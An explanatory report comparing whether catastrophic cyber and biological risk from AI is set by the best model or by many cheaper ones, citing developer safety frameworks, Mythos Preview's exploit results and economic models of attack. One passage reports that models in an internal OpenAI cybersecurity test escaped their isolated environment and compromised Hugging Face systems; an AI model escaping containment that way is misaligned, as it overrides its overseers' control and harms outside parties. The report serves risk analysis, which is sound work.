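# Does catastrophic cyber and biological risk from AI depend on the best model or on many weaker ones?

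## The question and the terms it needs

AI models can write software, find security flaws in it and answer hard questions about biology. The same abilities can help someone attack a computer network or cause an outbreak of disease. Since 2023, leading AI companies have published policies on how much such help a model may give before it becomes too dangerous to release. A company applying such a policy mostly looks at its own models, one at a time, but an attacker can choose from all the models available, and there may be many attackers.

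On the best-system view, catastrophic danger depends on the most capable AI system an attacker can use. On the many-models view, it grows with the number, cheapness and variety of models in use, even if none of them is the best. For example, a single group of attackers might have the best AI system in existence. Alternatively, that system might be out of everyone's reach, while several thousand people each have a cheap and clearly worse one that they can run as often as they like. The first situation is more worrying on the best-system view, but the second may be more worrying on the many-models view.

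### Models, scaffolds and uplift

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, so a model that was on the frontier last year may not be now. Most frontier models are closed, meaning that customers send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse a request, watch for misuse or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights"), run the model on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Specialised models do one kind of task. The most important kind for this report is the biological design tool, a model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules. Such a tool may outperform every general model at its own task but be useless for anything else.

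Attackers rarely use a model without a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, divides its work and checks its results. The same model can do more in a good scaffold than in a poor one, so it is hard to say how capable a model is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new AI laws, treats the result of a one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on its abilities, because scaffolds and testing methods keep improving.

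Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system, compared with what the same person can achieve using other available resources. The size of the uplift depends heavily on which resources are included in the comparison. For biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to judge whether a model is safe to release, compares against a beginner with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the equivalent document from the developer of the Claude models, suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Measured from 2021, a new model may give a great deal of uplift even if a free model already gives nearly all of it. A new model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and other resources.

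### What counts as catastrophic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI wrote that document to satisfy California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and notes in it that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. Anthropic gives no number. Its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

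In this report, "catastrophic" means harm that meets the Preparedness Framework's threshold, unless a sentence names another. The threshold includes figures and is high enough to exclude most of what people would call a bad accident or an expensive crime.

The choice has some bearing on the dispute. A low bar favours the many-models view because an attacker with modest means can reach it more easily than a high one. The words "single incident" favour the opposing view, since a thousand attacks that cost $10 million each would total $10 billion, yet none would count. The Preparedness Framework has no such phrase, but OpenAI tracks only capabilities whose harms would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied, which would probably also exclude much of the harm that builds up slowly.

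The framework also has two capability levels, which correspond roughly to the two views. A model reaches the "High" level by making known kinds of attack easier. For example, it might enable a person with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat, or remove the bottlenecks that limit the volume of cyberattacks. OpenAI describes the danger at this level largely in terms of likelihood, frequency and scale. The "Critical" level is for dangers without precedent, such as a model that can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems without human help. Zero-days are software flaws that attackers can use before the maker knows of them or has a fix. OpenAI is therefore concerned about both more attacks and more capable ones, even though it assesses models individually.

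This wording may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the Critical level and placed a model there for the first time.

### Three rules for combining contributions

Whether one strong attacker outweighs thousands of weak ones depends on how their contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the main possibilities for public goods, such as flood defences, which protect everybody regardless of who pays for them. Economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of individual contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) added two other rules. Under the "best-shot" rule only the largest contribution counts, and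 under the "weakest-link" rule only the smallest does.

The contributions of n people are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and the result is X. The last three columns of the table apply each rule to an invented case in which one person contributes 9 and a hundred others contribute 2 each.

| Rule | Formula | Everyday example | One 9, a hundred 2s | A hundred more 2s join | The 9 becomes a 10 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
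| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | A quiz team knows an answer if its best-informed member does | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Neighbours with buckets empty a flooded cellar | 209 | 409 | 210 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | A convoy moves at the speed of its slowest lorry | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The top row shows the best-system view in its purest form, where the result changes if the leader improves but not if a hundred more weak contributors join. In the middle row, the result depends mainly on the crowd, and improving the leader has little effect. In the bottom row, neither change raises X, which rises only if everyone at 2 improves.

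Real cases are often mixtures. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction, also titled *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a formula for some of them. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, this is the sum. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, it is the minimum, and weights in between give intermediate cases. Putting all the weight on the last term would give the maximum. The dispute between the two views is therefore partly about where the weight lies, which may differ between cyberattacks and biological attacks.

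Every newcomer in the table contributes exactly 2. If contributions instead vary widely and nobody knows in advance who will do well, each extra person adds another chance of an unusually high contribution, and of an unusually low one. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, makes a related point about computer systems that depend on the work of many people. When their costs of effort differ, the people at the extremes decide the outcome, so a larger team makes a system more reliable if efforts add up and less reliable if the weakest effort decides. For attackers, this means that numbers can matter even where only the best attempt counts. How much this complicates the best-system view depends on how much the attempts vary.

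Hirshleifer's arithmetic also works for attacks, although he was writing about things people want more of and only the attackers want an attack to succeed. Economists have already applied it to conflict. Chowdhury et al. (2016) study contests between two groups, including cases where one group's efforts add up while only the best or worst effort counts for the other. Varian adds an adversary to his own model and lets the chance of failure depend on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. In that model, the attacker gives up if defence costs less relative to what it protects than attack costs relative to what it gains. X in the table measures only the attackers' effort, so the same X may be harmless against one defender and ruinous against another.

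### What "adding up" and "best" can mean

The claim that many weaker models add up can mean four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Many weaker models can mean more attackers, because people who could not have tried before become able to. They can also mean more attempts by each attacker, because a cheap model costs little to run again. In either case, a single success may be enough for a catastrophe, so the risk is still "best-shot", meaning that it depends on the most successful attempt. Extra attempts matter because one of them might go unusually well. The chance of that may be large or almost zero, depending on how far the task is beyond a weak model's abilities.

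An attacker might also combine different tools in one operation, using a general model for planning, a specialised one for a technical problem and a scaffold to join the two. Variety then matters more than quantity, because each tool compensates for a weakness in the others and the combination improves the attacker's ability where it is weakest.

Finally, many smaller harms can accumulate. This is the only one of the four in which the total is simply the sum of the individual harms. A long wave of fraud and extortion might cost hundreds of billions of dollars without any event that people would recognise as a catastrophe. A rise in petty cybercrime would be good evidence of accumulating harm, and of more attackers or attempts, but it would not show whether any of those attackers could bring down a power grid.

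"Best system" can also mean either the best that exists or the best that a given attacker can obtain, and in late 2026 these are different systems. Google announced in September that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

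In its careful form, the best-system view is about what an attacker can obtain, which varies by attacker. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, but attackers who rely on these models have to wait out the lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in an open-weight one. A paying customer can use a stronger closed model but has to get past the developer's safeguards, and for some purposes a strong model that refuses to help is less useful than a weaker one that complies. A state might steal the weights of an unreleased model. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers to guard against both misuse of their products and theft of their weights, and at its highest capability threshold, against their own insiders too.

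A model can also do damage when no attacker has obtained it, so withholding it from attackers does not guarantee safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a report from the think tank CSIS, treats the episode as a case of both dangerous capability and loss of control, which is a separate danger from deliberate misuse.

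### Attacks as chains of stages

Cyberattacks and biological attacks both proceed in stages, and failure at one essential stage can stop the attempt. In broad terms, a serious cyberattack requires a way in, wider control, access to the systems that matter, and enough time to do damage before the defenders react. Nearly all of this happens on computers, where a model with the right scaffold can act directly. A biological attack also involves planning and design, but someone must then acquire materials, do laboratory work and release the result. Software by itself can only advise on those parts. OpenAI allows for this to change. It would classify a model as Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, the model could carry a biological threat through the full engineering or synthesis cycle with no human involved. The equipment would still do the physical work, and someone would still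 need access to it.

CSIS explains how AI changes an attacker's position by describing a ladder that leads to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents difficulty, regardless of how bad the harm would be. The ladder's rungs are expertise, money, materials, staff and access, and AI can add some of them. A well-equipped laboratory may lack only one rung that a model can supply, while a beginner lacks many, several of them physical. The same model can therefore be decisive for the laboratory and nearly worthless to the beginner.

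In a chain like this, each attempt follows something like the weakest-link rule, whatever rule applies across attackers. A better model helps at the stages where lack of skill or knowledge was holding the attacker back. If the obstacle is a missing laboratory, neither a better model nor a thousand weaker ones removes it.

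## The case that the best available system sets the danger

A missing laboratory stops an attacker whatever model they have, but many other obstacles are matters of skill. On the best-system view, the hardest of these stops almost everyone, and only a sufficiently capable model gets an attacker past it. AI companies' own documents supply most of the argument:

1. A catastrophic attack has a hardest step, which most would-be attackers cannot take. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier".
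2. AI systems below some level of capability cannot take that step either. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company accepts the risk from any model that reaches none of its thresholds, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to serious harm.
3. Adding more systems below that level does not help. A hundred people who can each jump one metre cannot clear a two-metre bar.
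4. The first system above the level therefore changes the danger abruptly. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company reserves its "Critical" label for capabilities that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm".

The argument depends mostly on the claim about numbers. Suppose each attempt with a weaker system has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is zero, as in the high jump, this chance is zero for any n. If p is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The argument therefore holds only if p is zero, or so small that no realistic number of attempts makes up for it. Defenders help limit the number of attempts, since a failed attack on a live network may alert them and spoil the next one.

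### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had passed such a level in cybersecurity and that it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all three problems by the time of the announcement.

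*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. In one test, each model tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. In another, each model ran once from each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale.

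| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on known Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Crashes at the two lowest levels of severity | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at the third and fourth levels | 1 | a handful |
| Complete control of the program's execution (fifth level) | 0 | 10 |

This is roughly the pattern we would expect from the hardest-step argument. Mythos Preview did a little more than twice as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at the easy end of the crash test, and at the hard end it did something Opus 4.6 had not done at all.

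The older model's true success rate may not have been zero. At a rate of one in 2,300, it would still have no successes in 7,000 runs about one time in twenty. On Firefox the rate was clearly above zero, since Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. If the two models had similar numbers of attempts, someone with the older one would have needed about 90 times as many to match the newer one's total. For that task, using the older model seems to make success more expensive rather than impossible, although 90 times the cost may deter many attackers.

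Mythos Preview needed repeated attempts too. Carlini and colleagues ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, and it produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The model also sometimes failed. For example, it found a serious flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart but could not build a working attack from it. A better model raises the chance that each attempt succeeds, and money buys more attempts, so a well-funded attacker with the best model has both advantages.

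Two other findings support the best-system view. First, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. A single advance can therefore turn many unskilled people into capable attackers at once, if they have access to the model. Second, the ability arrived quickly, although Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these tasks. Carlini and colleagues attribute the jump to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

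Anthropic restricted access because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. It warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. It wanted to give defenders what *Claude Project Glasswing* calls a "head start". Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

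A head start is useful only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers obtain a comparable model. Mythos Preview found potential flaws quickly, but people still needed time to check and fix them. By April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of those it had found. To avoid swamping them, Anthropic was having professionals check the most serious reports before passing them on. In 198 reports, the reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time.

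Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to eventually gain more than attackers. They compare the model to fuzzers, tools that feed programs huge amounts of random input to make them crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. The researchers say attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

Withholding the model protects people only if attackers cannot do much the same with what they already have, so other researchers' tests of small models on the same flaws matter a great deal to this dispute. How long the head start lasts depends on how soon open-weight models with similar abilities arrive. Anthropic never meant the restriction to be permanent for all models of this class. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access that lets qualifying security professionals use its most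 capable models with fewer blocks on cybersecurity work.

### Safeguards tied to thresholds

AI companies had been planning around capability thresholds for years before Mythos Preview. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts.

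The April 2026 edition of Google's framework has the clearest version of the hardest-step assumption. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for each. It calls these sets "Critical Capability Levels". Before releasing a new frontier model, Google tests how close the model is to each level. It also sets an alert some way below each level in case a model reaches that level between tests. A model that reaches a level for misuse needs safeguards and a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A model below every level needs neither, however many such models are already in use.

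Google also reasons that if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. This is best-shot reasoning, since adding a second model that scores 9 to one that already scores 9 leaves the maximum at 9. On the many-models view, the second model could still add danger by being cheaper or by being good at different things.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how much a developer's precautions can change when a model may have reached a higher level of capability. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, which was still in development. Its previous models had reached only the High level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring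 all uses in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training, though this was partly a response to the escape of its models into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI had concluded by September 1 that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. In a second test, made from 20 more recent flaws in a browser component, it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI still released Astra two days later, with stronger safeguards and with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI judged the danger by what a malicious user could get the model to do, which fits the careful form of the best-system view.

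None of these frameworks rests on that view alone. Google's April revision added a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but less than severe, including some from biological and chemical weapons. Google also accepts that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones. Attackers face a best-shot problem, since they need only one capable model and can choose which to use. This leaves developers with a weakest-link problem, because a single comparable model with poor safeguards can make everyone else's safeguards ineffective.

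Anthropic drew a similar conclusion when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It no longer promises to keep its own models' risk acceptably low regardless of what competitors do, because the overall risk depends on several companies. The current version, from July, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, but both still tie safeguards to thresholds.

### Experts and the hardest step in biology

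By the same argument, helping experts in biology matters more than helping novices. On the CSIS ladder, a novice is missing many rungs, while a trained team with a laboratory may be missing only one. The team also knows what to ask and can tell good answers from bad ones. A model weaker than the team's own specialists may save them time but would mostly repeat what they know, whereas one with knowledge they lack could determine whether they succeed.

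Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons reflects this case. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May to match more closely the danger it had in mind. The earlier version, added in March 2025, referred to substantial help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

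The obvious objection is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose there are 1,500 people without a biology doctorate for every person with one, and that the same tiny fraction of each group wants to commit mass murder. Novices would then carry out more successful attacks than experts unless an expert's chance of success was over 1,500 times a novice's. But if novices cannot take the hardest step at all, their chance is zero, and any successful attack would come from an expert. The disagreement is therefore again about whether a small chance is really zero, and also about whether a model can raise a novice's chance above zero. If it can, the number of novices would quickly start to matter.

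Another reason to look at experts is that people with some training can probably use a new capability well before beginners can. If a company waits to act until novices succeed in its tests, more skilled people may already have had dangerous help for a long time. Competent scientists who lack a particular skill may gain more than either beginners or leading specialists, since the specialists may need no help.

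Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. But the recommended safeguards are stricter for novel weapons. They should stop even well-funded groups from reliably getting around a model's restrictions or misusing stolen weights, while the safeguards for known weapons focus on individuals and relatively small teams.

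### Who reaches new capabilities first

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that the first system past a threshold will usually be built by whoever invests most in computing power. Better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the cost of training a model to a given standard. More people can then afford to reach that standard (the "access effect"), and everyone can train a better model for the same money (the "performance effect"). Because the performance effect also helps the largest investors, they can keep reaching new capabilities first while older ones spread.

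A simplified calculation shows how the two effects fit together. If two developers each spend a fixed amount per year and a dollar buys g times as much effective computing power each year, the smaller one reaches any given level later by

delay = log(larger budget ÷ smaller budget) ÷ log(g) years.

Suppose, for illustration, that g is 2 and one developer spends 16 times as much as the other. The smaller developer then reaches the larger one's current level after four years, when the larger one still has 16 times as much effective computing power. If progress is faster and g is 4, the delay falls to two years, but the larger developer keeps the same 16-fold lead.

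Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors have a particular responsibility to test their models for new dangers and share what they find. They also advise governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available. Project Glasswing puts some of this into practice, as the leading developer uses its head start to repair other people's software. However, the performance effect concerns who develops a capability first, and attackers can use a model that someone else developed. They may therefore gain a capability much sooner than their own budgets would suggest.

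### What should happen if the view is right

On hard tasks, success should jump from almost zero between one generation of models and the next, even where performance on easier tasks improves gradually. The crash test of Mythos Preview fits this prediction. It would be evidence against the prediction if a weaker model, given more attempts or a better scaffold, matched a stronger one on the hardest tasks at a cost real attackers could afford.

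If this view is right, older and weaker models should cause little catastrophic harm, however many people use them. They may still cause a great deal of fraud and extortion, because the argument covers only attacks that require a step weaker models can't perform. A year without a catastrophic attack would be weak evidence for the view, since such attacks are rare anyway. A catastrophe in which the attackers relied on an old, freely available model for the hardest step would be strong evidence against it.

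Finally, the danger should jump when attackers gain access to new capability, as when someone steals the weights of a leading model, finds a reliable way around its safeguards, or releases the first open-weight model that can carry out the hardest step of an attack. Lower prices for models that cannot carry out that step should make little difference.

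## The case that many cheaper models add up

On the many-models view, lower prices matter a great deal, even for models well behind the best. There are four arguments for this view, about cost, access, specialisation and the limits of defence. Each could be right even if the others were wrong. Most of the people who made them were addressing narrower concerns than catastrophe.

### Many adequate searchers

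Stanislav Fort replied to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview within two days with *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He argues that the system around the model matters more than the model for finding software flaws. Fort has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he founded AISLE, a security firm that sells such a system. The Next Web reports that AISLE claims its product is about ten times as cost-efficient as frontier models like Mythos.

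Fort divides the work into stages: choosing which code to examine, spotting a flaw, confirming that the flaw is real, and writing a fix or, for an attacker, building a working attack. These stages need very different amounts of intelligence. Success also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) the system can process per dollar and per second, and on the security expertise in the scaffold. A cheap model understands each piece of code less well, but it can look at every piece, while an expensive model costs too much to run on everything. Fort argues that many adequate models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

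Some invented numbers show when this works. A program has 10,000 files, with 100 flaws scattered among them. An expensive model costs $50 per file and finds 90% of the flaws in the files it reads. A cheap model costs 50 cents per file. Each time it reads a file, it has a 50% chance of finding each easier flaw in that file. Sixty of the 100 flaws are easier, and it never finds the 40 harder ones.

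| Budget | Flaws the expensive model finds | Flaws the cheap model finds |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | About 1 from 100 random files, or 9 if it picks files ten times as likely to have flaws | 30, from reading everything once |
| $500,000 | 90, from reading everything once | 60, from reading everything 100 times |

On a small budget, the cheap model finds many more flaws because it can cover more code, but on a large budget the expensive model finds more because the cheap one misses the harder flaws even after repeated searches. In *System Over Model*, Fort adds that different models miss different flaws. If two cheap models each missed 40 of 100 flaws, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only about 16 of the same flaws.

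Anthropic research described in CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) gives the argument partial support. AI agents working separately on 15 open-source projects found 21 flaws, while agents that coordinated found 266, nearly 13 times as many, using about four times as many tokens. The agents ran on strong models, so the result is evidence for good scaffolds rather than for cheap models. Anthropic also found that agents often act alike where people would vary, so extra copies of one model may add less than the same number of different models.

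Fort was writing about defence, but the security researcher Niels Provos points out in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) that attackers can run the same search. An open-weight model running in a scaffold Provos built found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used software library. He puts the cost of searching one project with commercial models at $30 to $150. Provos still thinks a model must meet a minimum quality for a scaffold to work. Some open-weight models now meet it, but a smaller one he tried could not run his scaffold at all.

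Sean Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, expects attackers to be limited mainly by the number of tokens they can buy, rather than the number of hackers they employ. He says this requires a model good enough for its search to make progress and a fast, automatic way to check whether an attempt has worked. It also helps if failure is harmless. Attackers can fail as often as they like on their own machines, but inside a victim's network one mistake can end the operation. Heelan says his experiments provide less evidence about this later stage, so the coverage argument is strongest for the work attackers do before they touch a victim's systems.

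Cheap searching could also change which targets are worth attacking. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe a criminal's gain from an attack roughly as

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack.

Suppose a criminal makes $1 per victim. Attacking a program with 10,000 users then brings in $10,000, which isn't worthwhile if the attack costs $50,000. If a model can do the work for $500, the criminal gains $9,500, and many programs have 10,000 users. Unreliable models are good enough for this, since a 10% failure rate reduces revenue by only about 10%. Models could also tailor an attack to each victim, which previously took too much human work to do on a large scale.

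The paper is mainly about crime, and it predicted that well-resourced states would gain little from the models of the time. Its argument extends to catastrophic risk only if the losses total hundreds of billions of dollars or some of that little-used software runs something vital.

A defender of the best-system view can reply that cheap models find only the flaws they can recognise, and that finding a flaw is different from building an attack. In AISLE's tests, small models recognised some of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, but the tests did not include building working attacks. Fort also accepts in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that Mythos is almost certainly much more powerful in general.

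### Falling costs and wider access

Cheaper models also let more people take part, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later another company claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

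Pilz and colleagues expect people to find many more uses for a capability once it reaches individuals and small groups, because individuals have a broader range of interests than companies do. Individuals also have a broader range of motives. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass harm. A capability available to a thousand people then has about a 0.1% chance of reaching such a person, while one available to a hundred million people reaches about a hundred of them.

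Most attackers would use a model that someone else had trained, so the price of running a model matters more to them than the price of training one. The price of running a model has also fallen. Carlini and colleagues report that by 2025 the small model GPT-4o mini was more precise than the original GPT-4 had been, at a hundredth of the price.

Pilz, Heim and Brown also describe "performance ceilings", beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. For example, software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and later improvements made little difference. Near a ceiling, the leaders' advantage shrinks as others catch up. If some kinds of attack have a ceiling, an attacker with last year's model may be about as dangerous as one with this year's.

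By August 2026, mid-tier models had become much more useful for hacking. CyberScoop reported that XBOW, a security company with a commercial interest in such tools, had tested models including the open-weight GLM-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Mid-tier models could now mostly do the moderately complex tasks they had struggled with six months earlier. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said these models had crossed a threshold at which they became worth using, more than they had caught up with the frontier. Because they are cheap, he said, users can give them more time, and then they "leapfrog the big frontier model". Extra time had not helped six months earlier, because open-weight models got lost on long tasks.

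Ziegler's account suggests a more careful version of the many-models view, in which the number of models matters a great deal, but only once they reach some minimum level of ability. Many models can pass that threshold, which may be well below the frontier. Ziegler thought that the trade-off between cost and reliability already suited attackers, who tend not to care about collateral damage. However, the *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) from his company, XBOW, describes an "enormous leap forward" by frontier models in the first half of the year.

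On the view that risk depends on the best model, wider access is dangerous only if the capability that spreads is enough for the hardest step of an attack. By the time it spreads, developers with stronger models may also have fixed the flaws that attackers would exploit. However, Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that this kind of defence may fail in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

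### General and specialised models together

Models also have different strengths, so an attacker might gain more from two different models than from two similar ones. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separates the risks of language models from those of biological design tools. Language models can collect scattered knowledge and explain it to non-experts, so they mainly widen access to what experts can already do. Design tools mainly extend what experts can do, which raises the worst harm anyone could cause. Sandbrink sets out the four possible situations roughly as follows.

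| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can do what only a few could do before |
| **With design tools** | The worst possible harm increases | The worst possible harm increases, and more people can cause it |

Access to both a language model and a design tool is worse than access to either alone because they help at different stages of an attack. Suppose an attack has a planning stage and a design stage, and the attacker's lower score decides the outcome, as in the weakest-link rule. The attacker starts with 3 out of 10 for both. A language model raises planning to 7 and a design tool raises design to 8, but with only one of them the result is still 3. With both, the result is 7. Language models might also make design tools easier to use by letting people give instructions in ordinary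 language.

Laboratory work could still limit the attacker. If the attacker scores 2 for that, the result is 2 with or without the software. Sandbrink expects AI assistants to have little effect on physical skills such as handling a pipette, but they might supply know-how that people can explain but haven't written down. He also points out that if AI makes laboratory work seem more achievable, more groups may try, which makes it more likely that one succeeds. In 2023, he described most of these risks as speculative.

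Specialised models can be small enough to escape rules aimed at the largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3. There are also many biological AI tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 from 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The count covers tools of every kind, whether or not they would help an attacker.

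A supporter of the best-system view could call the combination the best system available to the attacker. General models may also overtake the specialised tools, a possibility Sandbrink himself raises, and a single model might then be enough.

### Defenders with limited time

Attackers could also do more damage without becoming more skilled if the volume of work overwhelms defenders. A team that can fix 50 flaws a week keeps up when 40 arrive each week, but if 60 arrive, its backlog grows by 10 a week and passes 500 within a year, even if the flaws are no more serious than before. A modest increase in volume can therefore cause an abrupt change, much as a new capability does on the best-system view.

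Many organisations were behind on fixing security flaws before AI added much to the work. CyberScoop reported that in the 2026 edition of the American telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws, so AI probably doesn't explain the decline. The figures suggest that defenders had little spare capacity.

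The patching load has since grown. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to prepare for a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers previously unnoticed flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws in July 2026, a monthly record.

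A published fix can also alert attackers to the flaw it repairs. Users are then exposed until the fix reaches them, a period known as the patch gap. Axios reports that organisations may now have only hours to install a fix before attackers exploit the flaw. More fixes therefore leave the same staff with more of these short deadlines to meet.

Weak models can burden defenders even when they find no real flaws, because false alarms also use up defenders' time. According to Fort, a flood of false alarms ended the bug bounty programme (payments to outsiders who report flaws) for curl, a data-transfer tool found on billions of devices.

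People who think the risk depends on the best model reply that strong models caused much of this backlog, partly through Project Glasswing, and can also help clear it. A backlog leads to catastrophe only if it contains a way into a vital system that an attacker can use.

### What the view predicts

On both views, danger should jump when an open-weight model can first carry out the hardest step of an attack. If risk depends on the best model, the danger should then level off until a better one appears, but if it depends on many weaker models, the danger should keep rising as the open-weight model becomes cheaper and more people learn to use it, even if the best models don't improve. In that second case, withholding the best models would slow the growth in danger only a little.

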